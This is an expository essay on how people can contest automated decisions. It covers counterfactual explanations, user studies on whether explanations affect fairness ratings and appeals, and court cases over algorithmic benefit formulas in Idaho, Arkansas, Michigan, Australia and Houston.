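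Finally, the theorems don't cover objections to the lender's standards, some of which counterfactuals can support. If a lender would have approved the same applicant had she been a man, the counterfactual reveals a fault in the decision on her application, and she doesn't need to show that the model misjudged her risk.

### Which faults a counterfactual can expose

Huang and Grote sort faulty decisions by what went wrong, and they find counterfactuals most useful against discrimination. One of their cases is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers screened applicants with personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Behm could hardly blame the test for his rejection unless he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly. But that counterfactual was not enough, because he also had to show that his illness had caused the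 low score and had little to do with how well he would work. His earlier job reports helped him show this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

The second kind of fault is a pattern that holds for most people but not for this person. Someone with the right background knowledge can spot this from a counterfactual, as with Yaojun, the vegan with too much iron. The third kind covers clerical mistakes, wrong formulas and old data, which a counterfactual exposes only by chance.

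All three kinds run into what Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem, which is that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Suppose a company would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. A search for the smallest change might report only the extra year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because which change counts as smallest depends on a debatable measure of similarity. Counterfactuals that help people contest discrimination are mostly useless for recourse, since they involve things like race and age that people can't change. An organisation that provides only one counterfactual therefore can't serve both purposes.

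The lender could also choose the explanation that suits it best. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, two philosophers whom Huang and Grote cite, call this "explanation hacking" and would require the explanation that best shows why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that an unlawful factor can decide a case without being a main reason. Suppose Aisha's lender, which uses a points system, secretly took 3 points from every woman. A woman who scored 58 would have scored 61 and passed if she were a man. But those 3 points might be the smallest of the four items in her score, so a notice listing the three largest would leave them out.

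Checking for discrimination also requires counterfactuals that change more than one factor at once. A model might refuse a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With three such factors, each with one alternative value, there are 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person put a limited number of what-if queries to the model, with a case worker's help, to test their own suspicions. Behm could have asked whether a different test score, and then a different race, would have changed the decision, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a PhD. This would give the organisation less room to select a convenient explanation.

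Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have a limited number of queries, but mainly to check whether the correct data would change the decision. Aisha would need one query, which would show that she has 70 points with an income of $4,200. Huang and Grote's queries help people find grounds for a review, whereas Aisha's could settle the dispute if she can prove her income.

The proposals also differ in what the system returns. Huang and Grote describe counterfactuals about the decision, so the answer might be only "approve" or "refuse". Freiesleben and colleagues would return the model's estimate. Carla, the applicant with two mistakes in her file, saw her estimate rise to just under the threshold when only her income was corrected. Knowing that estimate would have encouraged her to check the rest of her file, whereas "refuse" alone might have persuaded her to give up. Estimates can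 also show that a forbidden factor affects the score even when it doesn't change the decision.

More informative answers make it easier to reconstruct the model or to infer private facts about the people whose data trained it. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on how many queries a person contesting a decision can make, although a lower limit makes her less likely to find what she needs. They don't say how she should use her queries. She might test her most plausible suspicions first, or spread her queries across different kinds of factor.

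She also might not know what to suspect. Behm, for example, may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with a personality test. Huang and Grote compare someone in her position to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A doctor solves this by asking questions, and Huang and Grote want the case worker to do the same. They also suggest telling people which factors the model relies on most.

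Queries about a protected characteristic can also miss discrimination through a proxy. If the model uses postcodes in a segregated city but not race itself, changing the applicant's race will not change the output. The applicant would have to think of changing the postcode, and then show that it stands in for race. A lender should therefore not treat an unchanged result as proof that it did not discriminate.

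Huang and Grote concede that case workers cost money, and they worry that well-off people would be better at using what they learn to adjust their applications. Neither proposal has been trialled, so nobody knows how many queries people would use or how many wrong decisions they would get reversed.

### What people understand from counterfactuals

User studies have tested which kinds of counterfactual people can follow. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, a 2024 conference paper by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, reports a study in which 264 adults in the United States saw 12 refused loan applications. The researchers excluded 12 people who failed basic checks and analysed the answers of the other 252. Half the participants saw exact values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and the other half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The values or ranges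 appeared in a table, a sentence or a set of number lines, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six combinations.

Participants answered 12 questions about which change would get an application approved, whether the system would approve an altered application, and which item was closest to turning an approval into a refusal. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw exact values. By a rough estimate, guessing would have gotten four right. Whether people saw number lines or sentences made no clear difference to their understanding, but those with number lines finished in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for those with sentences.

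Ranges had an advantage because most of the questions were about data near the suggested values, and a range often answers such questions directly. People given exact values had to guess how close was close enough. But real applicants face the same difficulty, since their income will rarely match a suggested figure exactly.

The participants' comments are more relevant to contesting than their scores. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the system had suggested particular values, such as a larger loan. Some called the suggestions illogical, and a few wondered whether the lender was predatory. Selbst and Barocas expect this reaction to start a challenge. But the experiment discouraged that reaction by telling people to set aside their assumptions and paying them a bonus for correct answers. VanNostrand and colleagues measured understanding, confidence, satisfaction and trust.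 They didn't ask anyone to contest a decision, and the participants had no facts of their own to compare with the file.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model. Each person got either no explanation, SHAP scores, an exact counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less. (The paper's abstract calls the study a within-subjects design, but each participant saw only one type of explanation.)

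In the first 20 rounds, people saw the model's estimate and then gave their own. Only the group with ranges was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation, and the gain was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, so the study doesn't show that ranges beat exact values. In the next 20 rounds, people predicted the model's estimate before seeing it, and no group did better than the others. The explanations may have helped people use a particular estimate without teaching them how the model worked.

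In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between giving their own estimate and using the model's. People who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they had all the facts about the house. These choices measure reliance on the model, which is close to the opposite of contesting it. Röber and colleagues did not ask anyone to challenge an estimate, and none of the participants owned the houses.

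Ranges could help people contest real decisions in a way that neither study tested. The software behind the 2024 experiment guarantees that the system will approve any application whose values all fall inside the ranges. Aisha's points lender could give the same guarantee for an income of at least $3,150, debt payments of no more than $1,260, at least six years in the job and no more than two recent applications. Her true data meet all four conditions, so she would know from the notice that the lender had some of her data wrong. She could also show, without asking anyone to rerun the system, that it would approve her with the correct data.

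## When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

An explanation can help people find a mistake or persuade them that there isn't one. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, press release, 10 November 2026). One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation.

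On a seven-point scale, intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Explanations also increased trust in the process. Participants' confidence that it was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

These averages measure what people said they would do in an imaginary case. Someone appealing a real decision has to find grounds, meet a deadline and perhaps pay a fee, so the number of appeals could fall by more or less than the averages suggest. Even with an explanation, the average stayed above the middle of the scale, so people still leaned towards appealing.

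Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations show people that the court respects their need to understand. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect matters in itself, but a court can treat someone respectfully and still get the case wrong.

### Hopeless appeals and sound ones

The drop in appeals could be good or bad. Many people who lose have no case, and an explanation that makes this clear spares them months of waiting and a second loss, and leaves reviewers more time for everyone else. But the explanation may equally have discouraged people who would have won. The press release describes three groups that received different explanations, but doesn't mention whether they also differed in whether the ruling was right. If they didn't, the averages can't show which kind of appeal the explanation discouraged.

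Suppose again that 1,000 of an organisation's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and that a reviewer reverses 75% of the wrong refusals that people appeal. Without an explanation, 20% of people appeal, whether their refusal was right or wrong, so there are 2,000 appeals. With an explanation, there are 1,600.

| | No explanation | Only rightly refused people are put off | Both groups are put off equally | Wrongly refused people are put off most |
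|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the wrongly refused | 200 | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Appeals by the rightly refused | 1,800 | 1,400 | 1,440 | 1,520 |
| Filing rate | 20% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 150 | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Correction rate | 15% | 15% | 12% | 6% |

The explanation does harm in the last two columns. In the middle column, it makes everyone a little more accepting of the decision, even though nobody has misled anyone in particular.

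The outcome in the last column could happen if surprise prompts people to appeal. Aisha spends 30% of her income on debts, so a refusal with no explanation would puzzle her, and she might ask the bank to look again. If the letter said "insufficient income", she might decide that the bank was stricter than she had thought and not appeal. An applicant who really did have too much debt would be less puzzled by an unexplained refusal.

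The Dublin results make the hopeful reading harder to accept, because the process explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation did (0.80 points compared with 0.93). The process explanation describes how the AI works in general, so it is the same whether someone's case is good or bad, and by itself it does little to help them tell which. It may have removed some mistaken suspicions, such as that the AI picked its answers at random, and an appeal based on such a suspicion would probably have failed. But someone who misunderstands how the AI works can still have a good case.

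### When fairness ratings should rise

Schoeffer and Kuehl call their standard for such cases appropriate fairness perceptions, meaning that an explanation should raise the fairness ratings of a fair system and lower those of an unfair one. Testing for this requires a comparison group that gets no explanation. Suppose that without explanations both systems score 3 out of 7, and that with explanations the fair one scores 5 and the unfair one 4. The explanations help people tell the systems apart, but they also lead people to rate the unfair one as fairer than they would have without an explanation.

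Some explanations can't meet the standard however they are worded. Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to test case-based explanations, which show an applicant the most similar past case in the model's training data. They note that these explanations would be identical for their fair and unfair systems, because both learn from the same data. An applicant who saw only the similar case couldn't tell which system had refused her.

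Participants also have to share the researchers' idea of unfairness. Schoeffer and Kuehl plan to check that people would object to unequal approval rates for men and women if they knew about them. Without this check, a calm reaction might only mean that participants didn't mind the inequality.

Their standard applies to the system as a whole, but people appeal individual decisions, and even a fair bank could have Aisha's income wrong. An experiment on appeals should therefore vary whether the decision is right. The Dublin study could have had half of each group read about a ruling with a mistake they could notice. A good explanation would make those people more willing to appeal and the others less willing.

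### What raises fairness ratings

Researchers know a fair amount about which disclosures make a refusal seem fairer, but most of their studies didn't vary whether the refusal was right. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had each refused them a home loan. The five refusal letters differed by only a few words. One gave no reason, two gave a reason, such as "due to insufficient monthly income", and two offered advice, such as that raising the applicant's income by 10% would improve their chances next time.

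On a five-point scale, the letter without a reason scored 2.08 for fairness. The letters with a reason averaged 2.97, and those with advice averaged 3.29. Adding a five-word reason raised the rating by almost a full point, although it contained no figure that anyone could check.

The advice is more worrying. Suppose Aisha's bank wrote that it would have approved her with an income a third higher. The bank would mean $3,200, a third more than the $2,400 in its file. Aisha earns $4,200, so she would probably take it to mean $5,600 and might conclude that the refusal was reasonable. By Langer and Valera's measure, this would be the better letter. They studied how to soften people's reactions to bad news, and suggest that explanations may help protect an organisation's image. They did not ask whether anyone would contest the refusal.

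Advice can make a refusal acceptable. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people about imaginary automated decisions. One approved of a bank that turned a man down but told him how much more income he would have needed: "reject him, but give him alternatives". That reaction is sensible if the man's file is correct.

Binns and colleagues also ran two online experiments with four styles of explanation: how much each factor counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. When each of 325 people saw only one style, or none, the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, the style mattered more, and they tended to rate the similar past case lowest.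 Langer and Valera's participants also read all their letters one after another, while a refused applicant usually gets only one, so their study may have exaggerated the differences between the letters.

The low ratings for explanations that cite a similar case don't show that such explanations are worse for someone contesting a decision. In one scenario, an insurer denied a driver called Sarah its cheapest price because a similar customer, Claire, later had an accident. Many people would find that a poor reason, so if it was the insurer's real reason, an honest explanation should get a low rating.

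In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of an explanation and a right to appeal. They told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only a list of the information Kim had supplied. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked cases where the system was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the refusal.

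Explanations raised ratings of the information Kim received, and a right to contest raised ratings of the procedure. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to either. Ratings of the procedure predicted how fair people thought the process was overall better than ratings of the information did.

The first result is not very surprising. Participants judged whether the bank's information was thorough, reasonable, tailored to Kim and easy to understand, and people given more information would be likely to say yes. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised these ratings most among participants who knew least about AI, who may also be the least able to notice what an explanation leaves out.

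The second result is based only on a description of the right to contest. Participants read that Kim could object and add information, or could ask for a new decision by another person, but they never saw an appeal heard. An organisation could presumably get the same improvement from an appeals process that never reverses a decision. Participants did seem to have some doubts, since on a scale from −3 to 3 they rated Kim's chance to be heard at only −0.81 or −0.65 with a right to contest, compared with −1.84 without one.

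Fairness ratings also depend heavily on whether the decision was favourable. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, which varied both the result and how much the system disclosed, a favourable result was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness and trust. When an organisation surveys its customers about fairness, the ratings therefore partly reflect how many of them it approved.

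### Whether people can spot a bad decision

People notice discrimination when an explanation states it openly. In an experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated a hiring decision as more unfair when it was explained by the applicant's gender than when it was explained by her experience or not explained at all. But the paper points out that an employer who wanted to avoid prosecution would never give such a reason.

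Real discrimination is more likely to work through a factor related to gender than through gender itself, and explanations are less helpful for recognising that kind of bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants judged applicants with the help of a biased model. Explanations helped them recognise the bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used a related factor. The explanations also made participants' own decisions less equal between men and women, even though they had become better at seeing that the model was unfair. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

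Those participants were deciding about other people, so they lacked an affected person's knowledge of her own life and had less reason to look for faults. An older experiment on people using AI advice, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), had a similarly discouraging result. The AI was right 75% of the time and people alone 63%. Explaining individual predictions didn't help people trust the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and it didn't make their final answers more accurate. The paper also re-examines an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This improved their accuracy because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

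A persuasive notice can look informative simply because most refusals are right. If nine refusals in ten are right, a notice that convinces everyone their refusal was right leaves 90% of people with an accurate belief, but it misleads the 10% whom appeals are meant to help. Evaluations should therefore report how accurately people judge right and wrong decisions separately.

In a few experiments, the AI made decisions about the participants themselves. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants applied for loans and believed that their pay depended on how much money they finished with. Some faced a model that treated men and women equally, and others faced one that favoured men, though the researchers did not actually pay women less. People rated the equal model as fairer, and people whom the model disadvantaged gave it lower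 ratings. They may have detected the bias, but given Pfeuffer's result, some of them may simply have disliked losing.

None of this gives a detection rate, the share of wrongly refused people who realise the decision was wrong. Binns, Langer, Yurrita and their colleagues could not have measured one, because they didn't make some refusals wrong and others right. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) described a planned experiment much closer to what is needed. It would put 400 people in the position of credit applicants whom a system had refused because they were women, and test whether explanations revealed this.

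A detection rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of rightly refused people who think the decision was wrong, because someone who distrusts every refusal will detect all the wrong ones. If an explanation raises detection from 50% to 70% and lowers false alarms from 50% to 30%, it has helped people tell wrong refusals from right ones. If both rates fall from 50% to 30%, it has only made people less suspicious of refusals in general.

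### Checking a notice before sending it

An organisation can find the worst problems in its notice by reading it as two people would. One is Aisha, who earns $4,200 a month but whose file lists her income as $2,400. The other is Noor, who really does earn $2,400. Both pay $1,260 a month on their debts, so their files match and they get the same notice. Every sentence in it should help Aisha see that she has a case or help Noor see that she doesn't.

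| Sentence in the notice | Aisha, wrongly refused | Noor, rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI system assesses every application carefully and consistently." | Learns nothing about her case | Learns nothing about her case |
| "We refused your application because of insufficient income." | May assume that the bank is strict | May assume the same |
| "We would have approved an income one third higher." | Thinks she needs $5,600 | Knows she needs $3,200 |
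| "We recorded your monthly income as $2,400 and your debt payments as $1,260." | Sees the mistake | Sees that the record is right |
| "We refuse applicants whose debt payments are above 40% of their income." | Works out that she is at 30% and should pass | Works out that she is at 52.5% and would lose on this ground |

The first three sentences would probably raise fairness ratings, but a letter containing only those would persuade people without informing them. The last two help Aisha win and spare Noor a hopeless appeal over her figures. They also come closer to the compelling evidence for revoking the decision that Huang and Grote ask for, rather than just hinting that something might be wrong.

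Some refusals don't follow a simple rule, and an organisation may have no single figure to give. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need justifications as well as descriptions of how a system works. For Aisha, the justification could be the bank's reason for treating a high debt ratio as a bar to lending. A justification can also be persuasive, so the bank should put it next to the facts it relies on, where Aisha can check whether it fits her case.

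Reading the notice this way won't show how people react to it, so the next step is a small simulation with mistakes planted in half the files. Half the people with each kind of file, correct or wrong, get the new notice, and the rest get the old one. The organisation then asks everyone whether they would appeal and on what ground. Suppose 60% of the people wrongly refused would appeal under the old notice. With about 170 people in each of the four groups, the organisation would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% under the new one. That takes about 680 people in all, fewer than the Dublin researchers recruited.

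The organisation should reject the new notice if it makes wrongly refused people less willing to appeal, even if they say the decision seems much fairer. It should also check what grounds they would give for an appeal. Someone who would appeal because "computers can't judge people" has not noticed that the income figure is wrong, so a reviewer may miss the error too.

If appeals fall once the notice is in use, the organisation should investigate before reporting the fall as a success. Staff can phone a random sample of people who didn't appeal, read them the main entries in their file and ask whether each is right. If the sample contains people like Aisha, the organisation can correct the decisions about them and rewrite the letter.

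## Disclosing how the system works in general

When Aisha's bank tells her that it refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, it discloses part of its general logic. This helps her because she can do the division herself. Many systems that set benefits or calculate debts also apply a formula, though often one with more steps, and a person or adviser who has the formula and the input data can redo the calculation.

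With a statistical model, by contrast, the bank could publish every weight, and Aisha could confirm that the arithmetic produced her score. She still wouldn't know whether the score was a good estimate of her chance of repaying, because a model can work exactly as its designers intended and be wrong about her.

### Redoing the sum

Idaho gives adults in one of its disability programmes a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state calculated it. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages on the help they needed. Software started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman in 2011–12, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which came to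 $30,167.94 before other adjustments.

Someone with this calculation can check it against the help she needs. If the assessor recorded that she needs "assistance" using the toilet when she needs "total support", she can find that line and ask for the higher amount. She doesn't need to know how the state chose the amounts.

But one year's calculation doesn't show people why their budget was cut. In July 2011 Idaho changed the fixed amount, the factors and their weights, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage, which summarises court cases, the notices gave the new budget without explaining why it was lower. The district court says copies of the assessment and the calculation were attached to the disputed notice, but it found that people still couldn't work out why their budget had been cut or challenge the cut effectively. By 2016 the court had rejected two of the state's proposed replacements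 for the notice.

People needed last year's calculation beside this year's to see why their amount had changed. Suppose a woman got $6,000 for help with using the toilet last year and gets $4,000 now (invented figures). If the assessor changed the woman's recorded answer from "total support" to "assistance", she can dispute the assessment. If the answer is the same and only the amount changed, the state has altered the formula, and a new assessment won't help her.

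Assessors could also make mistakes before filling in the form. They scored people's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, copied the scores onto worksheets and added them up by hand. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and it kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The publisher held the copyright and worried that people would learn how to answer.

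The court ruled that people couldn't prove a scoring error without the booklet, and that the ban violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. It suggested releasing only the scoring pages, under an order restricting their use. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the settlement let participants copy everything, including the assessor's scoring book. The problem came up again when Idaho considered a new assessment tool whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. The ACLU of Idaho (2023), a civil liberties group, reports that another federal judge ruled that the state could not withhold the manual at any stage, including appeals.

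An organisation that uses a formula should send people the full calculation. If the result has changed since last time, it should send the earlier calculation too. It should also let people copy the records behind each entry and use them at a hearing.

### When the formula is the problem

Redoing a calculation catches mistakes in applying a formula, but it can't show that the formula is sound. Australia's robo-debt scheme used an unsound formula that spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although the benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

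Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to owe money for benefits she was entitled to. If she knows that the government averaged her income, she can see the error and prove it with her payslips. Checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal the error, because the division is correct. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt had no valid basis. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging before the scheme began.

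In Idaho, the worst faults were in how the state had built its formula, and nobody could have discovered them by looking at their own calculation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the state began with 3,512 past records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nobody or contained unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million. The software ultimately used 733 records, or 21% of the original set. The state argued that this sample was still large enough, but the court replied that so many known errors suggested there were others that nobody had found.

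State officials estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of people too little, but they had never checked how many budgets were too low. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that hundreds of people could still have too little. It also noted that, when staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This suggests that the formula often missed things a person would notice, but it doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were too low, because people probably asked for reconsideration when they had a good case.

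A participant could not have used any of this evidence to find out whether her own budget was wrong, but the court concluded from the evidence as a whole that the formula was too unreliable to use as it stood and that relying on it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits.

### Winning one appeal or stopping the system

Arkansas also changed how it allocated home care. Midpage explains that nurses had set hours using their own judgement for about 17 years, often awarding up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could no longer adjust the result. The people who sued said that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a cut that would reduce 56 hours to about 32. Some went without food or missed treatments.

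Seven people sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in January 2017, according to the department's account. They won because the state's public notice of its new rules in late 2015 had not mentioned the new way of allocating care hours. In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on cutting their hours and ruled that they didn't have to go through individual appeals first.

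In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rules properly. The algorithm affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Legislators approved an emergency rule later the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The newspaper also reported that the federal agency that oversees Medicaid had told the state it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion.

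The ruling protected thousands of people at once, but it didn't decide whether the formula was sound or how many hours any one person needed. An agency that loses on procedure can follow the correct procedure and adopt the same formula again.

In Houston, the school district used a private company's statistical formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low ratings. Teachers saw their scores and a general description of the method, but the company kept its code secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. Even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had been unable to reproduce the scores. The district also said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. The case ended in a settlement.

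Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud, often without making clear what they had supposedly done. State staff later re-examined the about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and reversed roughly 93% of them. Because staff reviewed every such case, the corrections also reached people who had never appealed.

| Case | What people were missing | What happened to individual decisions | What happened to the system |
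|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | The reason for a cut, and the scoring booklet at hearings | The court restored the earlier budgets while the case continued | The court ordered the state to improve and test the formula, and later to replace it |
| Arkansas care hours | Public notice of the new method | The court stopped further cuts for the people who sued | The court banned the algorithm until the state adopted proper rules |
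| Michigan fraud findings | The facts behind the accusation | The state reversed most of the findings that the software had made alone | The state stopped letting the software decide alone |
| Australian robo-debt | A clear statement that the debt came from averaged income | Some people won at the tribunal, and many more got refunds after a class action | The government ended the scheme |
| Houston teacher ratings | The data and code needed to check a score | The district would not correct one score without recalculating the rest | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify |

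Lawyers were essential to the rulings and settlements that changed these systems, and some cases also needed statisticians. A federal district court in Idaho awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work and said that understanding the budget formula had been crucial to their success. Each side had an expert on the formula, and the two disagreed about how to repair it. A woman who coordinated services for participants told the court that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, so publishing a formula helps many people only if someone else can use it for them.

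These cases also can't show how often disclosing a formula leads to an ordinary correction. They reached court because they affected many people badly, and nobody counted how many people got a wrong budget or debt reversed after seeing the calculation. Still, the Idaho budget sheet and the robo-debt example show that a formula is worth disclosing because it lets a person point to the wrong entry or step.

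### What error rates can show

A statistical model may have no such step, but an organisation can still disclose how often the model is wrong, and for whom. In a hypothetical example, a lender tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers, half employees and half self-employed.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 800 |
| Of those, how many the model would have refused | 80 (10%) | 200 (25%) |
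| Borrowers who did not repay | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, how many the model would have refused | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
| Share of all the model's refusals that fell on people who repaid | 35% | 57% |

The model is right about 81% of borrowers overall, 87% of employees and 75% of self-employed people. The lender could truthfully advertise only the overall figure, which would hide the difference between the groups. More usefully for a self-employed applicant, the full table shows that most of the self-employed people the model would refuse went on to repay.

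That is a good reason to ask a person to look at her accounts. It doesn't show that she belongs to the 57% rather than the 43%. It also doesn't show that the lender broke its policy, because a cautious lender knowingly refuses many people who would have repaid. The test covers only people who got loans, so the model may be more or less accurate for people the lender usually turns away.

Error rates are stronger evidence against the system as a whole than against a single decision. If the two groups were men and women, the same table could support a discrimination complaint, or at least make the lender explain why it uses a model that wrongly refuses one group two and a half times as often as the other. In Idaho, the estimate that 10% to 15% of budgets were too low gave no participant a bigger budget, but the court relied on it in deciding that the state had to test the formula and offer everyone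 a better appeal.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree about the same person, relates more closely to the individual case. It arises because building a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number used to start training. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that an organisation rebuild its model many times using its own process, varying these choices at random, and tell each person how the resulting models split on their case.

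Suppose 38 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 62 would refuse her. If her data warrant approval, the 62 are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 38 are wrong. Whichever answer is correct, at least 38% of the models get her wrong. Theorem 4 states this generally. Write d̂ for the decision of a model drawn at random and d for the decision that her data warrant, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Then

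P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)} = min{0.38, 0.62} = 0.38

The theorem assumes that her data are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the equally good ones. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender must have no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. If all this is true, the lender refused her partly by chance, and a different starting number might have got her the loan.

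The 38% is the smallest possible chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her, before anyone knows what that model decided. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If her data warrant refusal, the 38 models that would approve her are wrong, and the lender's model is one of the 62 that are right. The theorem still holds, but she has no case. If her data warrant approval, the lender's model is wrong along with the other 61. Once the lender has refused her, the question is whether she deserved approval, and the theorem does not give the probability of that.

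The lender could reply that most of the models give the same result, which is some evidence in its favour if the models are usually right about people like her. It could also give a reason for choosing this model. If the model did better on recent applicants, that would undermine the theorem's assumption that the models are equally good. If the lender chose the model because it treats men and women more equally, that may justify the choice, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be right about her.

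The lender might add that some disagreement is inevitable near its threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a split can arise. With a threshold of 90%, the 100 models might all put her chance of repaying between 88% and 91%. These estimates are close, and she is a borderline applicant. Or the estimates might run from 60% to 98%, in which case the lender knows very little about her. Both cases could produce the same 38–62 split, so the lender should report the range of estimates as well. A wide range is a strong reason to consider facts the models didn't use, such as her record of paying rent.

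Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to draw its comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant, because otherwise it could look at her file and choose models that agree with its decision. The lender also needs many models. With 100 models, a count of 38 means that the true share is probably between 29% and 48%. With only two models and a true split of 50–50, both would give the same answer half the time, and the lender would then report no disagreement. The disagreement it reports would average 25% instead of 50%.

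Even when all the models agree, the decision can still be wrong. If Aisha's file contains the mistyped income of $2,400, all 100 models might refuse her because of the same mistake. Models trained on the same past loans can also make the same errors. A large split is therefore a sensible trigger for a careful review, but a small one is little evidence that the decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training many models would cost organisations money, and they don't test whether people who learn about a split are more likely to win their challenge.

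### Teaching people how a model works

How an organisation presents its model affects how well people understand it. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 199 people in the United States. The researchers invented 100 applicants to a master's course and trained a simple model to sort them into four bands, from strong reject to strong accept, using a weighted sum of facts such as grades and test scores.

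Participants saw one of five web pages, chosen at random. The control page listed only the facts that the model used. The other four showed applicants with the model's decisions, and differed in two ways. "White-box" pages had a bar chart of how much each fact had added to the result, while "black-box" pages showed only the facts and the result. Interactive pages let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, much like a what-if query, while static pages offered a fixed set of examples. Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the model would treat different applicants. The averages below are the researchers' statistical estimates.

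| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 |

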